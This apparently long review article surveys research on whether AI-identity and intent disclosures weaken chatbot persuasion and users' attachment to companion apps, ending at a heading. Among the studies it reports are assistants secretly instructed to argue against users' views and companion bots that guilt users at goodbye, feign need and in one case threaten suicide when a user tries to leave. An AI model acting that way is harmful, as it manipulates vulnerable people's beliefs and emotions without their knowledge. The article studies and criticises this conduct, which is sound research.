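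Persuasion knowledge may help mainly when people have something to argue against. The policy bots made claims that participants could question and that often contradicted views they already held. The shoppers had little reason to refuse a sponsored book that appealed to them. The people in conflicts were told they were right, which few people are inclined to dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the bot's influence may have come from making people feel understood, and none of their banners changed that feeling. If so, an intent disclosure might offer little protection from a companion chatbot that influences users mostly by agreeing with them.

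### From an experiment to a rule

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent disclosure to the EU's identity rule. The closest existing model is the EU's regulation of political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify their ads and name the sponsor, but it doesn't cover AI chatbots.

Their experiment tested one short conversation on issues they chose because people in an earlier study had been fairly easy to persuade about them. This choice gave the disclosures a substantial effect to reduce, but 12.6 points is not the typical influence of a chatbot. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion in both the more and the less persuadable half of the issues, so the choice of issues is less likely to explain the result. The disclosure's effect could still fade as people get used to seeing it.

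In ordinary use, a chatbot may have few chances to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an assistant for everyday tasks. For some of them, the assistant had instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people given the covertly persuasive assistant never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. An intent disclosure could therefore reduce persuasion much more in a campaign's chatbot than in an assistant that occasionally slips in an opinion, although users might well think they have a right to know about both.

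The intent disclosure also combined the bot's goal, its method, the instructions themselves, and the fact that the bot would conceal its purpose. A regulator can't tell from this experiment which of these a short notice would need to include. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a general warning might be enough and that naming the bot's position may add little, but only their second study made that comparison, and not precisely enough to rule out a moderate benefit.

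A general warning would also avoid relying on operators to tell the truth. The company or campaign behind a bot writes its own intent disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results give campaigns a reason to mislead. Participants who saw the bot's instructions thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign could avoid this by stating that its bot "provides information about the policy", which would be true but omit the aim to persuade. The researchers therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the bot's written instructions fairly easily, but a bias that the developer had trained into the model would be much harder to detect.

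## Experiments on whether a label weakens closeness

Even if a label does little to weaken a chatbot's arguments, it could weaken the bond a user feels with it. A reader can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but "I'm here for you" means something different coming from a person than from a program. In several experiments, people felt less close to a partner, or less comforted by a message, when they thought it was an AI, even though the words were the same. This is the best experimental support for using disclosure to limit attachment, but nearly all of it comes from comparing an AI label with a human one among people who had never interacted with their partner before.

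### Making friends in 15 minutes

Psychologists use the Fast Friends Procedure to make strangers feel close quickly by having them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized studies that used a 15-minute text version of the procedure with 492 students in Germany.

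Participants answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and studies, then eight main questions. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question. Some participants got small-talk questions, while others got "deep talk" questions about subjects such as their most treasured memory and what they valued most in a friendship.

The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, some from six people in a laboratory and some from Google's PaLM 2 model, which they had asked to invent six students and answer as them. Random delays made the exchange seem live. Before and after the main questions, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

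In the first study, the researchers told everyone that their partner was human. After deep talk, participants felt closer to the AI's invented students (4.48 on the nine-point scale) than to the real ones (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of them. After small talk, participants felt slightly closer to the real students, but the difference wasn't significant.

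The second study added two deep-talk groups who believed their partner was an AI. One group read the AI's answers, and the other read the real students' answers. The AI label reduced average closeness by 0.45 points, from 4.17 to 3.72 (95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.85). This is a small effect, with an effect size of about 0.25. If you picked one person at random from each label group, the one who believed their partner was human would feel closer about 57% of the time.

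The table shows average closeness after deep talk. The figures for the AI label are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Who wrote the answers | Participants thought the partner was human | Participants thought the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |
| Real students | 3.85 | About 3.7 |

Closeness scores were about 0.7 points lower under the AI label for the AI's answers and about 0.2 points lower for the real students' answers. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which fits the averages, but the difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.155), so chance could explain it. The data more firmly support the simpler conclusion that, averaged over both kinds of answers, people felt less close to a partner they thought was an AI.

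People grew closer to their partner even when the partner was labeled an AI. Between the warm-up and the end, closeness rose by 1.03 points in the AI-label groups and 1.21 in the human-label groups. These figures imply that the AI-label groups were already about 0.27 points behind after the warm-up, which is more than half of the final gap. The label therefore seems to have weakened closeness mainly by worsening first impressions. It may also have made closeness grow more slowly during the deep questions, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

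People also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, averaging 182 words instead of 198. Those who wrote more tended to feel closer, and Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the AI label made people less motivated to engage. The correlation doesn't show whether writing less made people feel less close or feeling less close made them write less. The share of words that disclosed something personal was almost identical under the two labels, so participants weren't noticeably more guarded when they thought their partner was an AI.

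Unlike Ballot and colleagues, Kleinert and colleagues excluded only six participants for doubting that the exchange was live. That is too few to explain the difference between the labels.

### The same comfort under two labels

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a model of intimacy in which people feel close to someone whose responses make them feel understood, validated and cared for. If a label makes a comforting message feel less caring, it may therefore weaken one cause of closeness.

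In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complicated situation they were dealing with. Each later received a reply written by either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of who wrote the reply, so some AI replies were labeled as human and some human replies were labeled as AI. In all, 456 people rated the reply they received.

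On seven-point scales, the AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of the reply by 0.3 points, the feeling of being heard by 0.7 and the sense of connection to the responder by 0.9. The smaller drop in perceived accuracy makes sense because a reader can check whether a reply sums up their situation correctly no matter who wrote it. Bing Chat ended its reply to someone who had lost their job with "You are not alone in this," and it is harder to take comfort in that if nobody is there. The figures come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language statistics course that reanalyzed the study's open data.

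Bing Chat's replies made people feel about 0.6 points more heard than other participants' replies did, but the AI label roughly canceled out this advantage. When replies were labeled honestly, people still felt about as heard by the chatbot as by a human stranger.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. Those who saw the human label rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Replies that emphasized shared feeling and care produced most of the effect.

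Some participants suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI to help write the reply, and they found it less empathic. Some of the loss in perceived empathy can therefore occur without a label, as people learn that a kind message may have come from a machine.

The result also held when Zhao (2025) independently repeated the first of the nine studies with a newer model and 272 people, in a class project titled *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Average empathy ratings were 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. The AI label significantly reduced how much people thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them, but not how well they thought it understood them.

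The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* offers one explanation for why people rate the same words lower when they are labeled as a chatbot's: people value empathy partly for what the giver gives up. A friend who listens until 2 a.m. has lost sleep and chosen to spend the time on you, while a chatbot gives up nothing. On this account, the label is relevant to how much the comfort is worth, so the lower ratings are a reasonable response rather than a prejudice against machines.

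### When the comfort is for someone else

The label seems to matter less to people judging a message meant for someone else. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had participants rate advice to a friend facing a breakup. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the AI label had no significant effect on how good or empathetic participants found the advice, although every average rating was slightly lower than under the human label.

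Two features of that experiment may have reduced the effect. The researchers chose advice that earlier readers had judged especially human-sounding, which could have made the AI label less believable. They also excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall their instructions correctly.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also studied onlookers. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than replies from trained crisis-line volunteers, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

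The table lists the effect size of the AI label compared with a human label, from largest to smallest. Some figures are calculated from published averages. One study in the table, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that advice seemed less empathic to people who thought a human had written it with AI's help, by about as much as it did to those who thought AI had written it alone.

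| Source | What people rated | Loss under the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Connection to the responder | 0.57 |
| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Zhao | Empathy of the reply | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of the reply | 0.34 |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | Empathy of the advice | 0.27 |
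| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner | 0.25 |
| Yin and colleagues | Accuracy of the reply | 0.22 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Quality of advice to someone else | About 0.15 (not significant) |

The label lowered ratings most when people received a reply about their own troubles and rated how it made them feel. An onlooker has little reason to mind whether the author of advice really cares about the person receiving it. Companion users talk about their own lives, so the studies of recipients are a better guide to how they would react. Even in those studies, the label's effect was small to medium, and people still rated the AI's replies highly.

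### Choosing between a person and an AI

The researchers assigned the labels in all these experiments, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose their own. Participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

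People chose the human deck significantly more often, but when they chose the AI's replies, they rated them higher. They felt more heard when reading these replies and thought more effort had gone into them. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies, but the third used a stronger set that included replies by crisis responders. A fourth study asked about participants' own experiences instead of imagined ones.

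The ratings may be too favorable to the AI, because people rated only the replies they had picked. Someone who chooses the AI deck is probably more open to what it offers at that moment than someone who avoids it. This problem doesn't affect the choices themselves, which are consistent with other research. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies were willing to wait longer for a human reply rather than take an immediate one from an AI, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), also concludes that people prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI higher.

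An up-front notice could therefore limit attachment by leading people to look for a human before they have used the chatbot. This would work best on a service where users might expect a person and can ask for one. But someone who downloads a companion app has already chosen an AI, and may have done so because no human was available at that time or at all.

### "Sam" and "Chatbot D12"

One small experiment raises the possibility that a label affects people who already know they are talking to a bot. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script and asked about subjects such as health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as a human research assistant named Sam and the other as Chatbot D12.

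People wrote more to Sam, the chatbot introduced as human, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. Yet Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that most participants suspected both were chatbots. Laban told Dolan that the introduction itself, rather than a belief that Sam was human, must have produced the effect. If so, calling a companion "an AI" might create some distance even for users who already know it is one.

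The experiment is far too small to establish this, and at most justifies running a larger one. Even with each person talking to both bots, a study of 22 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. It will miss most modest effects and exaggerate many of those it detects. Its results are also mixed, since people rated D12 as slightly friendlier and wrote to it more emotionally. "Sam" had a different name from "Chatbot D12" as well as being presented as human, so a friendlier name could explain part of the result. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and played along.

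### Why the results don't transfer directly to companion apps

The experiments compare people who believe their partner is human with people who believe it is an AI. In the closeness table above, the 0.45-point difference between the middle and right-hand columns measures the effect of changing that belief. A companion user who already knows they are talking to an AI belongs in the right-hand column both before and after a reminder, so this difference doesn't predict how the reminder will affect them. Kleinert and colleagues didn't test whether reminding people of something they already know, or interrupting the conversation, weakens closeness.

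Interviews about chatbot empathy suggest why reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might matter, even if they already know it. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described a chatbot's empathy as programmed imitation, but they did not dismiss it entirely. One said that with an AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" the empathy is real, because that is more comforting. A reminder might interrupt this pretense, but users might soon become absorbed again, as a movie audience usually does after a phone rings.

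The timing also differs. In the experiments, people learned what their partner was before they had formed an impression of it, and much of the gap in Kleinert and colleagues' study had appeared by the end of the warm-up. A reminder in the third month of daily use comes long after the user has formed a first impression. In Luo's sales calls, disclosure also hurt sales less when it came later.

The partner's answers in the Fast Friends study already existed, so it never responded to anything participants wrote, whereas a companion chatbot can ask how yesterday's job interview went. Longer exposure may also counteract the label's effect. In *Feeling Sorry for Someone?*, a conference poster by Kanero and Azmat (2026), 184 people listened to short or long podcast episodes with AI hosts. Disclosure made listeners attribute less agency to the hosts, while longer episodes made them attribute more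 capacity for experience. Listening to a podcast differs from having a relationship with a companion chatbot, but the chatbot might also seem more capable of feeling the longer someone uses it, even with a disclosure notice.

The participants also differed from the people legislators worry about most. Kleinert and colleagues recruited students aged 18 to 35 and excluded those with mental health problems or in therapy, so their results don't cover children or many of the vulnerable adults who might become dependent. Even under the human label, average closeness after 15 minutes was below the middle of the scale. A label that slightly reduces mild closeness might have much less effect on a bond built over a year, or it might have more if the user has more false beliefs for it to correct.

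The results apply much more directly to bots that pass as people. Suppose an online support service lets an AI answer under its volunteers' names. A truthful label would correct users' belief that they were talking to a person, and they would probably feel less heard and less connected as a result. That would give them some protection if the bot were using closeness to get money or personal information. If the service were only trying to help, the label would take away some of the comfort users came for. They would still have a right to know, but lower ratings of closeness wouldn't by themselves prove that the label had made them better off.

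### An experiment that would close the gap

To find out whether reminders weaken an existing bond, researchers would have to recruit people who have used a companion for months, confirm that they know it is an AI, and assign them at random to different messages. Three groups would be enough for the main question:

- no reminders
- a statement at regular intervals that the companion is an AI and not a human
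- a message at the same intervals that gives only the time spent chatting

The third group would separate the effect of the statement about identity from the effect of the interruption. A fourth group could read that the companion has no feelings, which Frei and Sparzynski want users to learn.

Article 47 would keep New Yorkers out of the group without reminders, but adults in California could take part.

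The experiment should last weeks rather than minutes. It could follow *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which tracked over four weeks how well people felt the AI understood them, how much they relied on it between sessions and how comfortable they were telling it personal things. For companion users, a trial could add questions from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) about whether people chat longer than they intended and whether they would become restless or irritable if they had to stop. It should also record hours of use and time spent with friends, to show whether any change in closeness goes with less emotional dependence.

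A trial of reminders would have to be large, because reminding people that their partner is an AI will probably have less effect than telling them for the first time. If the effect were half the size of the one Kleinert and colleagues found, the trial would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring everyone's attachment beforehand would reduce that number considerably. The researchers should also track loneliness and distress, since a reminder that weakens attachment might leave a user with no one else to turn to.

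## What studies of companion users show

No long-term study of companion users seems to have tested an identity disclosure. But several have followed people who knew they were talking to an AI, and interviewers have asked attached users what they believe about their companions. The results suggest how attached people can become even when they know their companion is an AI, and much of the case against reminders is based on them.

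### Three weeks of Replika

For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned some to chat with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks, and the rest to play word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

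Chatting with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, on satisfaction with social life, or on how participants thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But the trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group after one and two weeks (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but there was no significant difference by the end.

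Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that any social effects would depend on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine. They asked participants how much they thought Replika was conscious, had experiences, acted on its own and resembled a human. People who wanted company more on the first day rated Replika higher on these traits (a correlation of 0.40), although lonelier people did not. Those who rated it higher also thought it had affected their social lives more (0.52). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect.

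Everyone in the Replika group knew that Replika was a chatbot, but they disagreed about how much of a mind it had. Disclosing that Replika is a bot wouldn't contradict the belief that it has feelings, but the fuller notice that Frei and Sparzynski favor would.

It is less clear that changing the belief would help anyone. People who anthropomorphized Replika more reported better effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 in the final survey), but anthropomorphism had no significant link with their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. The path from anthropomorphism to reported effects was also just as strong among people playing word games (0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika). Believing that a word game has a mind is unlikely to improve someone's relationships, so part of the link may come from participants who give high ratings to everything.

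*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial comparing Replika with word games, in which the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. But the researchers paid participants to chat. Legislators worry more about people who seek a companion because they have nobody else, and the trial may have included few of them.

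### A month of ChatGPT

A larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measured emotional dependence directly (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), says that the researchers registered their questions in advance, recruited through the research site CloudResearch and paid each participant $100.

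In a month-long trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up more dependent on it, lonelier and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. Participants chose how long to chat, however, so growing dependence may have led to longer use. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether a month of it left people lonelier than a month without it.

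Few participants were close to the level of dependence that the laws aim to prevent. Their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a notice every three hours would probably never have appeared.

The randomly assigned features had small effects, some of them surprising. People who typed to ChatGPT ended up slightly more dependent than those who spoke to it, even when it used an expressive voice designed to be emotionally engaging. People who were assigned personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics (by about 0.06 points on the five-point scale). These comparisons adjust for time spent chatting, which could have biased the results because the voice and topic also affected how long people chatted.

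Participants who thought ChatGPT shared their emotions were more dependent at the end of the study, as were those who trusted it more. A notice that a chatbot has no feelings might help if believing otherwise makes people dependent, but dependence could equally produce the belief. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses to test.

### Following users for a year

Dependence may take longer than a month to develop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 people from an earlier experiment a year after it ended. In the experiment, 89 people were assigned to use a chatbot daily for five weeks for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles, while the other 60 used AI as they normally would. The 89 became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent.

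At the end of that experiment, participants also said why they used AI: to escape problems, for company, for entertainment or to get things done. People who felt any of these motives more strongly reported more problematic use a year later, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it. But participants reported their emotional use and their problems in the same follow-up survey, so it can't establish which came first.

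If purpose matters more than quantity, reminders that depend on hours of chatting will miss some of the people at risk.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who remained heavily engaged reported lower well-being, which the researchers attributed mainly to spending less time with other people in person. The estimated effect through reduced in-person contact was very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations less well-being for each additional standard deviation of engagement. Some users may also have turned to Character.AI because they already had little company.

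Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't complete the second survey. People who had lost interest in Character.AI, or whose lives had become much worse, may have been less likely to reply. Among those who completed it, 108 (25%) had stopped using Character.AI. People who started using it mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as anyone else. Of the 331 who kept using it, 217 described their use in terms of companionship at the second survey, up from 173 at the first.

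### Attached users who know it is an AI

In interviews and forum posts, people who know they are talking to an AI can describe their attachment in their own words, but these sources can't establish how common attachment is. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They filtered the posts by keyword and used a language model to select those that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. They then sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into themes.

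Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that awareness of the AI's artificiality "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew it wasn't real. Another had a panic attack when they found the site was unavailable. A third felt that a character had died when an update changed its personality.

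The account of guilt is the most useful one for judging reminders, because the user felt guilty even after correctly stating the fact that a reminder would have given. The chatbot's messages are a more likely explanation for such feelings, since another user described a character that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away.

The keyword filter favored posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts to recover, so the collection was likely to mostly describe problems. Nobody verified the posters' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labeled as written by teenagers were labeled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

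For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so they probably heard from unusually committed users with unusually dramatic stories. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) also describes users who were deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots were sentient.

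Chat logs don't rely on people's memories. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding purely fictional role-play. Behavior that can indicate emotional overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). A reminder could therefore make users rely on a companion less without preventing much harm. The sample is again selective, because only 167 of the 303 users in the original survey agreed to donate any chats, and those with the most painful or embarrassing ones may have refused.

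*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), another study of companion users, acknowledges that it may have missed casual users and people who keep their companions private. The same is probably true of most interview and forum research. Someone who tried a companion for a week, got bored and deleted it has little reason to post about it or answer a recruitment notice.

### The argument against reminders

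In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo questioned mandatory reminders in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Campos-Castillo explained their reasoning in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), and Laestadius did so in Kokal's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026).

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders are unlikely to reduce dependence, because attached users already know that the chatbot isn't human. They also think reminders could backfire by encouraging people to confide in the chatbot, which builds attachment, or by distressing people who have no one else. The table separates what researchers have observed from what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer.

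| Claim | Evidence | Direct or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users know that the chatbot isn't human. | Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's earlier study of Replika users; other interviews and forum posts | Direct |
| Knowing this doesn't stop people from becoming attached. | The same studies | Direct for some people, but the studies can't tell how many |
| People confide in chatbots partly because they aren't human. | Users' own explanations | Direct, though self-reported |
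| A reminder makes people confide more. | No test with companion users | Inferred |
| Confiding in a chatbot strengthens attachment to it. | Decades of research on self-disclosure; mixed results for chatbots | Partly direct |
| A reminder makes isolated users more distressed. | Users' reports of sadness that their companion isn't human | Inferred |
| A reminder could increase the risk of suicide. | Writings of a few young people who died; Replika users' reports of distress | Inferred |

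Campos-Castillo told Higley that people confide in chatbots because they don't expect to be judged, and Frei and Sparzynski argue much the same. A user in the collection by Namvarpour and colleagues gave the same reason for speaking freely. But people who already confide for this reason won't necessarily confide more when a notice repeats that they are talking to a chatbot. In the label experiments by Kleinert, Warren-Smith and their colleagues, people wrote less to a partner introduced as an AI, which suggests, if anything, that a notice would lead them to confide less.

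Evidence on whether confiding in a chatbot builds attachment is also mixed. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who disclosed more at the start were not significantly more likely to use chatbots for companionship a year later. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, discussing personal topics slightly reduced dependence, although answering a prompt about what one is most grateful for reveals less than most confessions do. But participants in that trial who typed disclosed more and became more dependent than those who spoke.

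The concern that reminders may cause distress is based on what researchers call a "bittersweet paradox", in which users draw comfort from a chatbot but are also sad because they know it isn't human. Some users evidently think about this without a notice, but a reminder could still come at a bad moment, such as when someone has just written that nobody else cares about them.

Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users were especially distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically or broke the illusion, and that some described feeling suicidal as a result. But a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger may be much more upsetting than a disclosure notice from the operator, because the companion itself seems to be gone. The risk from a notice probably depends on whether it appears beside the conversation or the companion has to say it.

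The most serious claim is that a vulnerable user, told that the companion can't be reached in this reality, might attempt suicide to leave this reality and join it. Campos-Castillo cites a young person's final message expressing that wish, and two teenagers' notebook entries about "shifting" to another reality. This suggests that some young people in crisis had the idea, but not that a reminder gave it to them. Campos-Castillo accepts that outside stress may have driven both the teenagers' interest in shifting and their chatbot use. Ordinary trials are unlikely to show whether reminders increase the risk of suicide, because even a trial with several thousand participants would include too few suicides to compare.

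The wording of the notice also matters. Campos-Castillo described New York's reminder as also telling users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", a statement the enacted law doesn't require. A lonely person might well find that statement more hurtful than a reminder that the companion isn't human, but it is also more likely to tell them something they hadn't accepted.

Neither researcher wants chatbots to deceive people. Laestadius would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are and ban ambiguous marketing. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, both think reminders may be useful in some contexts and are probably less risky when a conversation isn't emotionally intense. They want research on when to show reminders and when to pause them.

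### Why reminders might still help

Studies of attached users can't show how many other people a notice kept from becoming attached. Suppose that 1,000 people try a companion app and 100 of them would become attached if they saw no notice. Interviewers would find 60 attached users if a notice prevented 40 of those attachments and 100 if it prevented none, and in both cases all of them could truthfully say they knew the companion was an AI. Researchers could detect the notice's effect only by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't.

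This makes Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's evidence weaker than it first appears, but it doesn't establish that notices work.

Users may also be less certain about what a chatbot is than their answers suggest. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". One teenager in the Reddit study sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in real life or in a chat.

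Young children may not know that they are talking to an AI. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". A disclosure could correct that mistake if they understood it. The finding is less relevant to a 15-year-old who has chosen a character from a menu on an app.

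Mental illness can interfere with understanding in other ways. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not realize what a chatbot can't do for them, such as provide care in a crisis. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other over many conversations, which strengthens harmful beliefs, deepens the relationship and isolates the user. Such a user might have known at first that the companion was software, so a later reminder makes more sense for them than an up-front notice alone. But people hold on to delusions despite contrary evidence, and one sentence every few hours would have to compete with a chatbot that might be agreeing with the delusion in every reply.

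According to Kokal, a health advisory from an expert panel of the American Psychological Association also encourages developers to build in reminders. The panel's support is a reason not to dismiss reminders, but expert judgment can't substitute for a trial with companion users.

### Regulating the design instead

If attached users aren't confused about what they are talking to, lawmakers could focus on how the chatbot treats them. Oduro (2026) argues for this in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, written on behalf of the research institute Data & Society. For more than a year, the institute's researchers talked with chatbot users, therapists, developers and policy specialists. Users said they turned to general-purpose chatbots when they were alone and vulnerable, often to discuss things they couldn't tell anyone else. Overall, these users knew they weren't talking to a human.

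Oduro concludes that notices are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm, and recommends restrictions that would protect adults as well as minors. States would ban chatbots from simulating a human presence or encouraging users to withdraw from other people. They would also restrict designs that discourage users from leaving or keep them dwelling on the same emotions, and require chatbots to become less intense over time. Independent auditors would test how chatbots behave in high-risk situations.

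These proposals fit what users describe. A rule against feigned distress would address the guilt in the Reddit posts and the companion that threatened suicide, while a notice would not stop a companion from sending such messages. Some experimental evidence also supports the proposals. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users said goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement. Banning them should make it easier for users to leave, although nobody has yet shown that it would reduce dependence over months.

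Some human-like features are better targets for regulation than others. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who typed, so a rule that only made chatbots sound colder might not help. There is a stronger case for banning specific kinds of pressure, such as asking the user to stay.

Oduro wants to keep disclosure and recommends regular reminders that explain a chatbot's limitations, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, which users may not know. She also wants these reminders to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges, when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider reminders most dangerous.

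That disagreement will be hard to resolve by experiment. Laestadius told Kokal that researchers would have to study people in emotional crisis, a state that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and would struggle to get ethical approval. The major chatbot companies already have the relevant data. She would like them to share it with researchers and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

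## Does repeating the notice help?

Legislators have chosen reminder intervals ranging from 30 minutes to three hours with no experiment to guide them. Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the web found no study that varied how often chatbot users see an identity disclosure. Luo's sales experiment varied the timing, but each customer heard only one disclosure in one phone call. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people an opening card and then a persistent banner, so their result can't separate the effects of the two.

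The case for repetition therefore depends on studies of other repeated messages, and on working out how often a reminder would appear at all.

### What each kind of notice could do

An up-front notice reaches users before they form an impression of the chatbot, which is when the label seemed to matter most in the closeness experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, but it can't help someone whose belief changes later. A persistent label is there whenever a user starts to wonder, but it doesn't interrupt the conversation and is easy to stop noticing. A timed reminder does interrupt, but it appears on schedule whether the user is asking for a recipe or confiding something personal. A reminder triggered by what the user or chatbot writes could appear when it is most relevant, if software can detect when that is.

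Repeating the notice makes the most sense for people who are unsure what they are talking to. Karen Shen, a researcher quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), says some users don't know chatbots aren't real "because they're so convincing", and her team thinks reminders within the chat could help. The same article reports that building real-world relationships did the most to reduce dependence among emotionally attached users, and a notice can't build those relationships for them.

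### Two weeks of warnings inside a chat

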